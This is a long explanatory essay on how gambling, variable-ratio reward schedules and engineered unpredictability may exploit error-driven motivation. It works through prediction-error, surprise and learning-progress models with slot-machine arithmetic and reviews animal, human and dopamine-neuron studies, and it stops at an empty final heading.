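# Gambling, variable rewards and engineered unpredictability as exploits of error-driven motivation

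## How error-driven motivation works and what it means to exploit it

A prediction error is the difference between what a learner expected and what happened. Psychologists have treated such errors as a main driver of learning since the late 1960s, and engineers build them into programs that learn by trial and error. Errors also seem to motivate people and other animals, who return to activities that surprise them or at which they are improving. Some artificial agents explore their surroundings for the same reasons. This usually helps the learner, because errors tend to occur where there is something worth knowing, and shrinking errors tend to be a sign of growing skill. Slot machines, social media feeds and some video games can produce errors, or the appearance of shrinking errors, without giving users the knowledge or skill that would normally come with them. Why people keep using them is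 less obvious than it seems, because most theories of learning imply that a competent learner would stop.

How a learner can be exploited depends largely on which quantity it seeks. The main candidates are reward prediction error, surprise, learning progress and information gain. An imaginary slot machine is enough to show how they differ. Each play costs 1 and pays 9 with probability 0.1, and otherwise pays nothing.

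### Reward prediction error

The psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats learned little or nothing about the newcomer, although the outcome followed it every time. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit this result, which psychologists call blocking, with ruling out the older view that closeness in time is enough for learning. An outcome teaches when it violates a prediction. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the idea into an equation in 1972. In its simplest form, a learner holds an estimate V of the reward to come, receives a reward r, and corrects the estimate by a fraction α of the difference:

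V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate α is between 0 and 1.

On the machine, V is the payout that the player expects from a play. If the learning rate shrinks with experience so that V is the average of all past payouts, V settles at 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. A win then gives an error of 9 − 0.9 = +8.1, and a loss gives an error of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Wins come one time in ten, so the average error is 0.1 × 8.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. The price of 1 doesn't change the errors, because it would be subtracted from both the reward and the estimate. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) point out in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that a reward that arrives only with some probability produces an error on every trial, but the errors must average zero, because a nonzero average would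 keep moving the prediction until the average reached zero.

Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a trial as a single event. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, extends it to every moment within the trial. Leaving out the discount for delay, the error at time t is

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t) − V(t − 1)

so a change in the forecast counts as an error even when no reward has arrived. Suppose that a light sometimes comes on halfway through a spin, and that when it does the chance of a win rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected payout jumps from 0.9 to 4.5, which is an error of +3.6 before any money has moved. If the spin then loses, an error of −4.5 follows. Designers of gambling machines have a good deal of room to work with in that interval. The same quantity has a prominent place in neuroscience, because the firing of many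 dopamine neurons resembles it, though how far the resemblance goes is now in dispute.

### Surprise and the part of it that learning removes

Surprise is the size of the error in predicting an observation, whether or not the observation is welcome. One way to measure it is to square the error. Once V has settled at 0.9, the squared error averages 0.1 × 8.1² + 0.9 × 0.9² = 7.29 per play, and it is still 7.29 after ten thousand plays. While V is wrong, the average is 7.29 + (0.9 − V)², which comes to 8.10 for a beginner who expects nothing. Practice can remove only the extra 0.81.

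Those two parts correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) defines epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty as uncertainty that comes from the learner's ignorance and shrinks with informative experience, and aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty as randomness that would remain even with infinite data. Researchers can build the second kind into a test world. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half the cells of the grid show a new pattern of 200 random binary pixels at every visit, so an agent's error there cannot fall below a floor set by that randomness. Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what the learner can observe. A slot machine may run on a fully deterministic program, but a player who sees only the reels can predict them no better than dice.

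Learning progress is the earlier error minus the later error over some stretch of practice. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, describe it as the rate at which performance changes with time and explain why it would be a sensible guide for curiosity. An agent that seeks high error drifts toward whatever it is worst at, including tasks that nobody could learn, whereas one that seeks progress avoids both what it has already mastered and what is random or far beyond it. On the machine, the beginner's error falls from 8.10 to 7.29, a total progress of 0.81, most of which comes early, and after that there is no more progress.

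Information gain is how far an observation changes the learner's beliefs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, here taken between beliefs after the observation and beliefs before it. It is never negative, whereas learning progress turns negative whenever performance slips. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove how it relates to surprise. They measure surprise as −log p, where p is the probability that the learner had assigned to what it then saw. For an ideal Bayesian learner, which revises its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires,

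expected surprise = expected information gain + irreducible entropy

where entropy is the average surprise left over once the learner knows how its world works.

A player at the machine keeps being surprised long after there is little left to learn about the odds. Suppose a learner at first thinks every chance of winning from 0 to 1 equally likely. The learner expects 1 bit of surprise from the first play, of which about 0.28 bits would be information about the odds. After a hundred plays, the expected information gain is down to roughly 0.007 bits a play and still falling. Surprise, however, settles at an average of about 0.47 bits a play for as long as the player stays, since a win carries 3.32 bits and a loss 0.15. Every spin still gives the player information about its own outcome, but only information about the odds helps with the next spin, and that runs out.

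### Who should stay at the machine

Of four agents playing the same machine, each driven by one of the four quantities, only the one rewarded for surprise itself has a reason to stay. A learner that maximises reward stops because each play has a price of 1 and returns 0.9 on average, a loss of 0.1. An ideal seeker of learning progress stops because it can make no progress, and a seeker of information about the odds loses interest a little more slowly. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, lists getting stuck in front of a source of noise as a characteristic failure of agents driven by prediction error. The standard example is known to programmers as the noisy television. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent's own reward would cure this whole family of problems and looks to limits on resources instead. Gamblers face such a limit, since someone who starts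 with 100 and never leaves will last 1,000 plays on average.

The surprise-seeker is a poor model of the gambler because it would prefer a screen of random digits to a slot machine. The screen gives 3.32 bits per digit, seven times what the slot machine gives, and is free to watch, yet nobody has built a lucrative business on random digits. In *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, the philosopher Manuali (2025) thinks that uncertainty about reward makes an activity more addictive. He declines to extend the claim to uncertainty in general, partly because heavy machine gamblers seem to seek a reliable state of absorption.

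Reward learning does not add value to a reward for being uncertain. Niv and colleagues imagine a choice between a certain reward and a gamble with the same average reward. The choice depends on the value predicted at the start, which is equal for both. Later events that were not predicted at that point cannot make someone more likely to choose the gamble.

An account based on reward can still keep the player seated if the learner departs from the ideal, and there are several ways to do that. One is to weight recent plays more heavily. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, a win lifts V from 0.9 to 1.71, and it takes six losses in a row to bring V back under the price. Another is early luck. A player who wins on the very first play and then keeps a plain average will not see that average drop below 1 until the ninth straight loss. Clark (2014), in *Disordered gambling*, describes a model by the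 neuroscientist David Redish and colleagues that gives early wins a central place, and cites a study in which 26% of a group with gambling disorder reported a big win, averaging $620, the first time they ever gambled. (These are memories, and a memorable win is the sort of thing people remember.)

The effect of early luck fades, but learning less from losses than from wins distorts the estimate for longer. Redish's model includes something similar, in which a gambler may conclude after a loss that the circumstances were different that time and keep the original estimate. In a crude version, where losses move V at half the rate that wins do, V settles at about 1.64 instead of 0.9. The player then expects to gain 0.64 on every play, and experience will never lead them to quit.

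This matters for a popular explanation of why gambling resembles drug use. In an earlier model, Redish proposed that addictive drugs trigger a dopamine signal that acts as a positive error and that learning can never cancel, so the value of drug-taking keeps rising. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, suggest that reward uncertainty may work in a similar way because learning can never eliminate its errors either. But the positive and negative errors at the machine cancel out on average, so V fluctuates without a consistent trend. The analogy holds only if something makes the errors positive on average, and their persistence alone does not do that.

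Someone who seeks learning progress can also be misled if they judge it from short runs. Suppose a player wins three times in twenty plays, then once in the next twenty. If the player's estimate has settled at 0.9, the average squared error falls from 10.53 to 4.05. This drop looks like a large gain in understanding, but it is due only to luck. Over many runs the false gains and setbacks balance, but a player who notices the gains more than the setbacks would have a reason to continue.

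The player may also keep playing because they haven't yet learned that the machine loses them money on average. Payouts on this machine have a standard deviation of 2.7, while the expected loss is only 0.1 per play. It takes about 2,900 plays for the expected loss per play to be twice the standard error of the average payout, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. A player who waits for that much evidence will usually run out of money first. Continuing to play through an evening of losses is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with the player's motivation.

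### Wanting and liking

These quantities are not feelings, and whatever keeps a person playing need not be pleasant. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, separate "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, from liking, the pleasure of having it. They base this distinction on experiments in which rats showed one without the other. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or pursued any reward of their own accord, yet they made the normal facial expressions of enjoyment when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. In other rats, researchers paired encounters with an electrified rod with stimulation of the amygdala, a region that feeds into the same motivational circuits. These rats kept coming back to touch the rod and climbed a barrier to reach it, though the shocks stayed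 unpleasant.

Uncertainty appears to act on wanting. Robinson and Berridge report that a cue followed by reward half the time attracts rats more strongly than a cue followed by reward every time. However, Heck and colleagues report that animals given a direct choice almost never prefer the uncertain reward. An animal can evidently work harder for an uncertain reward without choosing it, so the vigour of its response is poor evidence of preference and even poorer evidence of pleasure.

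Van de Cruys proposes in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* that experience feels good while prediction error is falling and bad while it is rising, whatever the amount of error. On this view, once a player's prediction error on a gambling machine no longer trends up or down, the player should get no lasting pleasure from it beyond lucky runs.

### What makes something an exploit

Here, an exploit is an arrangement that produces a motivating signal without the benefit that the signal normally tracks. An exploit can arise without a designer, and if there is one, they need not have bad intentions. Calling something an exploit requires a claim about what the signal is normally good for, and evidence that the signal, rather than something else, keeps the subject engaged.

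Animal researchers have worked out part of the test. *Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014) describes a task in which a rat chooses between a small, certain portion of food and a larger one that often fails to arrive. If the larger portion is five times the size, the two options yield the same amount of food on average when it arrives 20% of the time. Above that point, a preference for the large portion is uninformative, because a rat drawn to large rewards and a rat maximizing its food would both choose it. Below that point, a rat that keeps choosing the large portion is giving up food. Paglieri and colleagues insist that the option favored by the drive under study must never also be the one with the best payoff. The imaginary slot machine breaks even at a winning chance of 1 in 9. A chance of 1 in 10 is just below that point, so the player loses money on average.

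Persisting at a loss does not by itself show exploitation because, as Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge, a rat may persist out of insensitivity to risk or rigid habit. They also found that rats kept choosing the large, unreliable portion when the same flash of light accompanied both its delivery and its omission, and they suggest that the light had become rewarding in itself. If so, removing the light from the omissions without changing the odds should weaken the preference. A change in behaviour when only the signal changes, in a subject with enough experience to know the odds, would be about the best evidence of exploitation possible.

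Evidence about products on the market rarely reaches that standard. Manuali asks whether a feature is a likely "difference-maker", meaning that an activity would tend to be more addictive with the feature than without it. He bases his answer on the feature's presence in gambling and gaming and on a plausible causal story. But gambling machines combine uncertain reward with fast play, running scores and bright lights, and we cannot tell from their popularity which of these makes them addictive.

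"Benefit" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. A cinema ticket also costs money and returns none, and a person who enjoys the slot machine at 0.1 a play may be buying entertainment at a fair price. If enjoyment is the benefit, a financial loss alone does not show that the player is being exploited. Better evidence would be wanting that exceeds liking, as when players continue after they have stopped enjoying the game or say they would rather stop.

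## Variable-ratio schedules in pigeons and rats

Popular explanations of why people keep playing slot machines usually go back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who put hungry pigeons and rats in a box where pecking a disc or pressing a lever produced food. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that links responses to rewards. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the animal must make the same number of responses for every reward, such as twenty on fixed-ratio 20. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number varies unpredictably around a fixed average. On an interval schedule, the first response after a fixed or variable wait produces food, so the animal gains very little by responding faster.

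Slot machines use a close relative of the variable-ratio schedule called the random-ratio schedule, in which every response has the same chance of being rewarded. On a random-ratio 20 schedule, that chance is 5%, as Doyle, Freeman and Huskinson (2025) explain in *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders*. Zack, St. George and Clark (2020), in *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction*, write that a random number generator determines a slot machine's outcome at the moment the player presses the button.

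The distinction between variable-ratio and random-ratio schedules matters most during a losing run. Suppose an experimenter sets up a variable-ratio 20 schedule by drawing each requirement from the numbers 1 to 39, all equally likely. The first response then has a 1 in 39 chance (about 2.6%) of producing food. After 30 failures, only nine requirements remain possible, so the chance has risen to 11% and a pigeon would be right to expect food soon. On a random ratio with the same average, the chance stays at 5% however long the run has lasted, which is why a gambler who feels that a win is due is wrong.

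### What the pigeons did

In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and Skinner published long records of pigeons pecking for food. On fixed ratios, the birds paused after each reward, longer when the ratio was large, and then pecked quickly and without a break until the next one. On variable ratios, the pause mostly disappeared and the birds pecked at a high, steady rate. The pause makes sense, since a bird that has just eaten on a fixed ratio must complete the full number of pecks before it eats again, whereas on a variable ratio the next peck might bring food.

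In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner observed that slot machines, roulette and horse races all pay on a variable ratio, and he likened the pathological gambler to a pigeon that pecks five times a second for hours. He thought the gambler's overall gain or loss had almost no bearing on how well the schedule worked.

A high rate of pecking is weaker evidence of compulsion than it looks, because ratio schedules reward speed, as piecework does. On a variable-interval schedule, food is still unpredictable, but pecking faster earns almost no extra food, and pigeons peck steadily at a lower rate. Unpredictability therefore removes the pauses, but much of the fast pace on ratio schedules occurs because each extra peck brings food closer.

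### Why responding outlasts the reward

Intermittent reward is also known for its effect on extinction, the decline in responding after the experimenter stops providing food. Extinction usually takes longer in animals that were previously rewarded for only some of their responses.

Arithmetic explains much of this persistence. If every press so far has been rewarded, one failure is a strong sign that something has changed. If one press in ten has been rewarded, at random, a run of 28 failures still has a probability of 0.9²⁸, or about 5%. At one in twenty (random-ratio 20), a run of 58 failures is about as likely. A sensible animal would also consider how often levers stop working. If it initially gave a 1% chance that the one-in-ten lever had stopped working, it would need 44 straight failures before that became the likelier explanation. An animal that knew the odds would persist for just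 as long even if it disliked uncertainty.

By the same reasoning, rare reward differs from unpredictable reward. A fixed-ratio 10 schedule also delivers food once per ten presses, but an animal that could count exactly would know after a tenth press without food that the schedule was no longer in effect.

On its own, Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts that animals rewarded intermittently will stop pressing sooner once rewards end than animals rewarded every time, which is the opposite of what usually happens. With a reward worth 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate V is 1 for an animal rewarded on every press and fluctuates around 0.1 for one rewarded on one press in ten. If each animal stops once V drops below 0.05, the first gives up after 14 unrewarded presses and the second after about 4. Making the intermittent reward ten times larger would only make the second animal persist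 as long as the first. An account based on reward prediction error therefore needs a further step in which the learner infers whether it is still in the same situation as before. Redish's model of gambling includes such a step.

It is less clear how far slow extinction explains gambling, because a slot machine keeps paying at its usual rate. Players lose money because that rate is too low. Slow extinction may explain why a long losing run doesn't drive them away. But Zack and colleagues note that players on commercial machines see a payout on roughly half their spins, and at those odds the chance of five spins in a row without a payout is only about 3%. Small, frequent payouts should make players quicker to notice a change. If players persist because they infer that nothing has changed, they must be waiting for the larger and rarer wins.

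### Whether animals choose the unpredictable option

Giving animals a choice of schedules helps show whether they prefer a variable ratio, since an animal may work hard on one only because it has no alternative. Doyle and colleagues describe experiments in which rhesus monkeys chose between two levers that delivered the same dose of cocaine, one on a fixed ratio and the other on a variable ratio with the same average. At an average of 30 presses, two of four monkeys reliably favoured the variable lever. In a later experiment, with somewhat different doses and timing, five of seven favoured it at 100 presses, as did all six tested at 200.

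This seems to contradict the finding by Heck and colleagues that animals almost never prefer an uncertain reward when they have a direct choice. The two may be compatible, because a variable-ratio lever always pays in the end and only the amount of work varies. Some of the rewards also come very quickly, and Doyle and colleagues think that this may be what attracts the monkeys. Animals value a delayed reward less, and most of the drop comes early in the delay. The usual formula is

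V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures how steeply the animal discounts. In the example that Doyle and colleagues give, where k is about 0.1, a reward worth 100 immediately is worth 30 after a delay of 25 units and 15 after 50. An option that pays immediately half the time and after 50 units the other half is worth (100 + 15)/2 = 57.5 on average, almost double the value of a certain wait of 25. With an average delay of 100 units, the mixed option is worth 51.25 and the fixed one only 7.5. The gap widens as the average grows, which matches the monkeys' stronger preference at 200 presses.

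On this account, unpredictability has no value in itself. Doyle and colleagues add that, with rewards other than drugs, the preference for the variable schedule is strongest when the smallest requirement is a single response and weakens as that minimum approaches the fixed ratio. This fits the account, but raising the minimum while keeping the same average usually narrows the whole range too, so the result doesn't fully separate the effect of quick rewards from that of variety. A cleaner test would use a light to show the monkey, as soon as it chose the variable lever, how many presses it would need this time. If quick rewards are the attraction, the monkey should still prefer the variable lever.

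Delay cannot explain every result. When both levers required exactly 30 presses, all four monkeys preferred one that gave 0.02, 0.1 or 0.18 milligrams of cocaine per kilogram of body weight to one that always gave 0.1, although the average doses were equal. One monkey still preferred the variable dose when its average was lower than the fixed dose. Paglieri and colleagues look for this kind of preference, in which an animal accepts less reward on average. But only one monkey showed it, and that monkey may simply have valued the largest dose out of proportion to its size.

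The effect of a variable schedule also depends on what else is available. In another experiment with monkeys, switching cocaine from fixed-ratio 100 to variable-ratio 100 made them choose it more often when the alternative, food, required 50 or 100 presses. The switch had no effect when food required 25 presses. The effect was also greatest at small to moderate doses and largely disappeared at high ones. Doyle and colleagues conclude that unpredictable supply matters most when drugs take a lot of work to get and come in small amounts, conditions they consider typical for drug users living in poverty.

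### Rats with a history of unpredictable reward

Singer and colleagues tested whether a long period of unpredictable reward changes an animal's response to amphetamine, a drug that releases dopamine and makes rats move about more. They had healthy male rats press a lever for saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener, for an hour a day over 55 days. Half worked on fixed-ratio 20 and half on variable-ratio 20. They then gave all the rats a low dose of amphetamine. *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli* (2014) reports that the variable-ratio group moved 50% more than the fixed-ratio group. After a saline injection the two groups moved equally, so the difference depended on the drug. Repeated doses of amphetamine cause a similar change, which researchers call sensitization.

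Mascia and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region central to motivation. As Doyle and colleagues report, dopamine overflow there was greater in rats working for saccharin on a variable ratio than in rats on a fixed ratio, especially when the requirement was large. A later dose of amphetamine also released more dopamine in the variable-ratio rats. These rats then took amphetamine at a higher rate when they could work for it on a schedule that required more presses for each successive dose. Inferences about the odds of getting saccharin can't explain these later differences, because by then the rats were no longer working for saccharin. The differences are the best evidence in this group of studies that unpredictable reward does more than make a change harder to detect.

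The evidence on risky choice is weaker. Zack and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats poked their noses into a hole for saccharin, on a fixed or a variable ratio, before moving to a gambling task with four options. The two options with the largest portions of food also brought long time-outs, so rats that chose them got less food per session. Rats with a fixed-ratio history consistently preferred the better options, but those with a variable-ratio history did not. However, there were only eight rats on each schedule, and the groups did not differ significantly when compared directly over the last five sessions. The variable-ratio rats had also earned more saccharin during training, which makes it harder to attribute their choices to unpredictability alone. In a later experiment from the same laboratory, a variable ratio led to risky choices only when the light before the saccharin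 was also an unreliable signal.

The first of those experiments also included rats that did nothing to earn their saccharin but received it whenever a partner in another box earned some. These rats also became more sensitive to amphetamine, though they later chose sensibly in the gambling task. Sensitization, at least, seems to need only rewards that arrive without warning, not a ratio schedule.

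Some evidence comes from people. Zald and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers who won money either on every fourth trial or unpredictably on one trial in four. Compared with a baseline task, only the unpredictable wins released a significant amount of dopamine in the striatum, the larger region that contains the nucleus accumbens. Zack and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Hernandez and colleagues, who found that predictable and unpredictable electrical stimulation of the brain produced the same dopamine overflow.

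The rats that worked for saccharin gave up only effort, and no rat in these studies could end a session with less saccharin than it started with. The studies also don't show that a history of variable reward makes a drug harder to give up. Doyle and colleagues found no research on whether unpredictable access to drugs slows extinction or increases relapse. They cite one experiment with a non-drug reward, in which animals from the variable group responded more during extinction, but the experimenters had varied the schedule, reward size, reward probability and access periods all at once.

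### The most addictive schedule?

The experiments above give some support to the claim that variable ratios have a stronger effect than fixed ratios when rewards are small and take a lot of work to earn. They can't establish the common claim that the variable ratio is the most addictive schedule of all, because they don't compare it with variable intervals, on which rewards are also unpredictable. Everyday examples don't support that claim much either. People who sell insurance by telephone work on a variable ratio and seldom have trouble stopping at the end of the day, while smokers get nicotine from every cigarette, which is close to a fixed-ratio 1 schedule. Zack and colleagues, who think that uncertainty is central to gambling addiction, acknowledge that much of daily life is uncertain and that most of it is not addictive.

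The claim is even weaker if addiction is a matter of habit. In *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, van Timmeren and Clark (2026) explain that, according to habit theory, people first use drugs for their effects and later use them automatically in response to familiar cues. A habit in this sense is more than something a person does often. The standard test is to make the outcome worthless, for example by letting a rat eat its fill of the food it has been working for. A rat that presses the lever for the food should then slow down, while one that presses out of habit should continue.

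Habits form faster on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson argues that this is because an animal on a ratio schedule constantly experiences the link between effort and reward, as pressing more brings more food and pressing less brings less. On an interval schedule that link is weak, so the action can more easily become independent of its goal. Van Timmeren and Clark add that habits may also need predictable outcomes, because surprises keep attention on what one is doing. Slot machines therefore seem poorly suited to forming habits, since they pay out on a ratio schedule and their outcomes are unpredictable.

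They suggest that although wins are uncertain, the excitement of a bet, or the relief it gives from distress, comes with the bet itself and is largely predictable. This answers the point about surprise. It answers the point about the schedule less well, because excitement that follows every bet is still a reward on a ratio schedule, with a ratio of one, and a player who bets faster gets more of it. If the suggestion is right, it also weakens the idea that gamblers keep playing for the prediction errors. A fully habitual player would be responding to the sight of the machine, and the errors might have helped to establish the behaviour without sustaining it.

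Nobody seems to have run the decisive test on people with gambling disorder, which is to make the outcome worthless and see whether they keep playing. Van Timmeren and Clark found no such studies. The nearest evidence comes from a laboratory task in which each choice usually, but not always, leads to a particular second stage, where only some choices are rewarded. After a win, a person who plans considers whether the first choice led to the second stage it usually leads to, whereas someone who relies on simple reinforcement repeats whatever came before the win. Three studies, one with 49 gamblers and 33 controls, found less planning among people with gambling problems than among controls. A smaller study, with 15 gamblers and 17 controls, found no reliable difference.

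Wagner and colleagues tested 30 regular slot machine players once in a café and once in a casino with the machines in use. The players planned more in the casino, although the researchers had expected them to rely more on habit there. A later virtual reality study found the same shift toward planning in people with and without gambling problems.

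## Dopamine neurons when reward is a coin toss

In 2003 the neuroscientists Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in two macaque monkeys while the animals waited for drinks whose probability ranged from zero to one. The neurons responded to prediction errors much as temporal-difference learning predicts. Some also showed activity that the theory had not predicted, and the researchers thought it might help explain why people gamble.

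### A brief response and a slow ramp

The monkeys saw a picture on a screen for two seconds, and then a spout delivered either a little diluted raspberry syrup or nothing. They didn't have to choose or do anything. Each of the five pictures signalled a different probability of syrup, either 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Training lasted about five weeks, and the monkeys saw each picture 100 to 200 times a day. They learned to lick more in anticipation when syrup was more likely, which shows that they understood at least roughly what the pictures meant.

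If a drink is worth 1 and arrives with probability p, the theory predicts an error of about p when the picture appears. It predicts a second error two seconds later, 1 − p if the drink arrives and −p if it doesn't. The average response of the 188 neurons fitted this pattern. As the probability rose, the burst of firing at the picture grew and the burst at the drink shrank, almost disappearing when the drink was certain. Firing dipped when a possible drink didn't arrive. Uncertain drinks still set off a burst after the pictures had been shown thousands of times.

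Some neurons also fired gradually faster between the picture and the drink. This ramp was largest when the probability of a drink was 0.5, smaller at 0.25 and 0.75, and absent at 0 and 1. Even at its largest, it was modest. In one set of recordings, the average rate rose from 2.5 impulses per second before the picture to 3.9 in the half-second before a drink with a probability of 0.5 was due. Only 29% of the neurons sped up significantly at 0.5, compared with 9% when the drink was certain.

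Uncertainty alone didn't produce a ramp. When a picture was followed half the time by a second, meaningless picture, the neurons responded to neither. The size of the possible rewards also mattered. When the monkey always got a drink but couldn't know which of two sizes it would be, the ramp was highest when the sizes were furthest apart.

The researchers suggested that this extra dopamine might make uncertain rewards attractive in themselves. In the wild, an animal that can't predict its food usually hasn't found the right cue yet, so it would benefit from being drawn to places where it is unsure. A casino has no such cue to find. If they are right, gambling exploits a signal that normally marks uncertainty an animal can reduce by learning, but that responds just as strongly when learning can't help.

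### How averaging could create the ramp

Niv and colleagues argued that the ramp might not exist on any single trial. Dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest, so their rate can rise much further than it can fall. In these recordings, good surprises raised it by up to about 270% and disappointments lowered it by up to about 55%. Disappointments therefore don't fully cancel good surprises when researchers average the firing over many trials.

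Take the moment when the drink is due. The prediction V comes from earlier trials and averages p. With probability p the drink arrives and the error is 1 − V. With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the error is −V, which the neurons display as −dV, where d is a fraction between 0 and 1. The average displayed error is

p(1 − p) − d(1 − p)p = (1 − d) p(1 − p)

The average is zero if d is 1, as the theory requires, but positive if d is smaller. It is then proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of the reward, which is largest when p is 0.5. Niv and colleagues set d at 1/6, which gives an average of 0.21 for the coin toss, 0.16 for probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and 0 when the outcome is certain. On average, neurons that signal only prediction errors would therefore look as if they signalled uncertainty.

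That explains extra activity when the drink is due, but the ramp starts earlier. Niv and colleagues therefore assumed that the brain keeps a separate prediction for each moment after the picture appears, and that learning moves an error back one moment per trial. Suppose every prediction is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.8 (as in their simulation) and the monkey gets a drink. The error is +0.5, which raises the last prediction before the drink to 0.9. On the next trial, the prediction jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 at that last moment, an error of +0.4. This raises the prediction one moment earlier by 0.32, so an error of +0.32 appears there on the following trial.

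Missed drinks send negative errors back in the same way. At a probability of 0.5 they are as common as the positive ones, and the true errors cancel at every moment. Once the negative errors are shrunk to a sixth, the averages for the three moments are about 0.13, 0.17 and 0.21, which is a ramp. (This follows one error at a time and ignores how errors from different trials overlap.)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the travelling error would be only 0.05 after one step and 0.005 after two, so the ramp would nearly vanish. Niv and colleagues used this to explain why the ramp is small or missing when the picture disappears some time before the drink is due, even though the monkey should be at least as uncertain as when the picture stays on. Animals learn slowly under those conditions, which would correspond to a low learning rate.

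### The reply

Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz replied six weeks later in *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty* (2005). Their strongest argument is based on the order of trials. If the ramp consists of prediction errors moving back from the time of the drink, activity just before the drink is due should be higher when the same picture led to a drink last time, and lower when it led to nothing. At a reward probability of 0.5, they found no such difference in 51 of 54 neurons, or in the 54 taken together. Chance alone would produce about three exceptions. A low learning rate could hide the difference, but it would also flatten the ramp.

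They also varied the size of the drink. Three pictures each signalled a 50% chance of a drink, which was 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 millilitres depending on the picture. The ramp was higher for larger drinks, but the burst when the drink arrived was the same for all three, apparently because the neurons adjust to the range of rewards on offer. In Niv and colleagues' model, the ramp is made of those bursts, so it should also have been the same for all three.

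The evidence from single trials is weaker. Fiorillo and colleagues showed neurons that seem to speed up within a trial, but acknowledged that it is hard to be sure, since any one impulse might be a travelling error. A neuron firing three times a second produces only about six impulses in the two seconds. Niv and colleagues had proposed a better test, recording many neurons at once and averaging their activity within a single trial.

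The reply weakens the idea of travelling errors more than the point about averaging, which still holds for the moment when the drink is due. The ramp comes after the choice, so even a real uncertainty signal could draw someone into gambling only if its value carried back to the cue. If it did, the burst at the cue should be larger for an uncertain reward than for a safer one with the same average. But *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010), a review, reports that the burst doesn't distinguish between a likely small reward and an unlikely large one when their averages are equal.

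### Ramps without uncertainty

Dopamine can also ramp up before a reward that is certain. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) played mice an eight-second tone that always led to sugar water, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. A ramp appeared only when both the tone's pitch changed steadily, indicating how close the reward was, and the gap between trials was short, averaging 8 seconds rather than 55. Mice running down a virtual corridor for sugar water also showed ramps only when the gaps were short.

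The reward was certain, so uncertainty about it can't explain these ramps. Travelling errors can't easily explain them either, because prediction errors don't last when a reward is certain. The ramps may be a different phenomenon from the one in the monkeys, which saw unchanging pictures and had gaps between trials more than four times as long as the trials. The mice licked about as much in anticipation with a ramp as without one, which counts against the idea that ramps directly increase motivation.

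Floeder and colleagues designed the experiment around a rival theory, in which dopamine helps an animal work out the causes of a reward after receiving it. Instead of asking how often a reward follows the cue, the animal looks back from each reward and asks how often the cue came first. It then converts the answer with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The backward probability for the coin-toss picture is 1, because the picture came before every drink it could have predicted. It differs from a picture that guarantees a drink only in the second factor, which is 0.5 here. Every win on a slot machine likewise follows a spin, so a player who looked back from wins and corrected too little for the number of spins would overrate the machine.

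Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. With 60 seconds between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation. With 600 seconds they needed about 9, so learning took roughly the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials with the shorter gap and 3.6 with the longer one. The backward-looking theory predicts that a longer gap reduces the number of trials needed in proportion, and the standard temporal-difference model that Burke and colleagues fitted could not reproduce this. The rule failed at gaps of an hour, where the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. If the rule applies to people, a machine that pays out ten times as often wouldn't build up a player's expectations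 any faster per hour.

Other recent work favours prediction errors. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced natural rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres to test whether the circuit carries out the steps of the algorithm. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) used a task closer to gambling, in which mice chose between two options whose odds switched without warning. Their dopamine release best matched the prediction errors of a model that keeps estimating which option is currently better. A gambler who thinks a machine has turned "hot" is making the same kind of estimate, even though the machine's odds haven't changed.

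The two camps also disagree about how to interpret experiments that add extra rewards between trials. Qian and colleagues found that these rewards weaken a learned cue more when they arrive unannounced than when another cue precedes them, and took this as evidence that animals predict forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that the animals may treat the two cues as equivalent, so every announced reward would still seem to follow the learned cue.

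### Errors that never vanish

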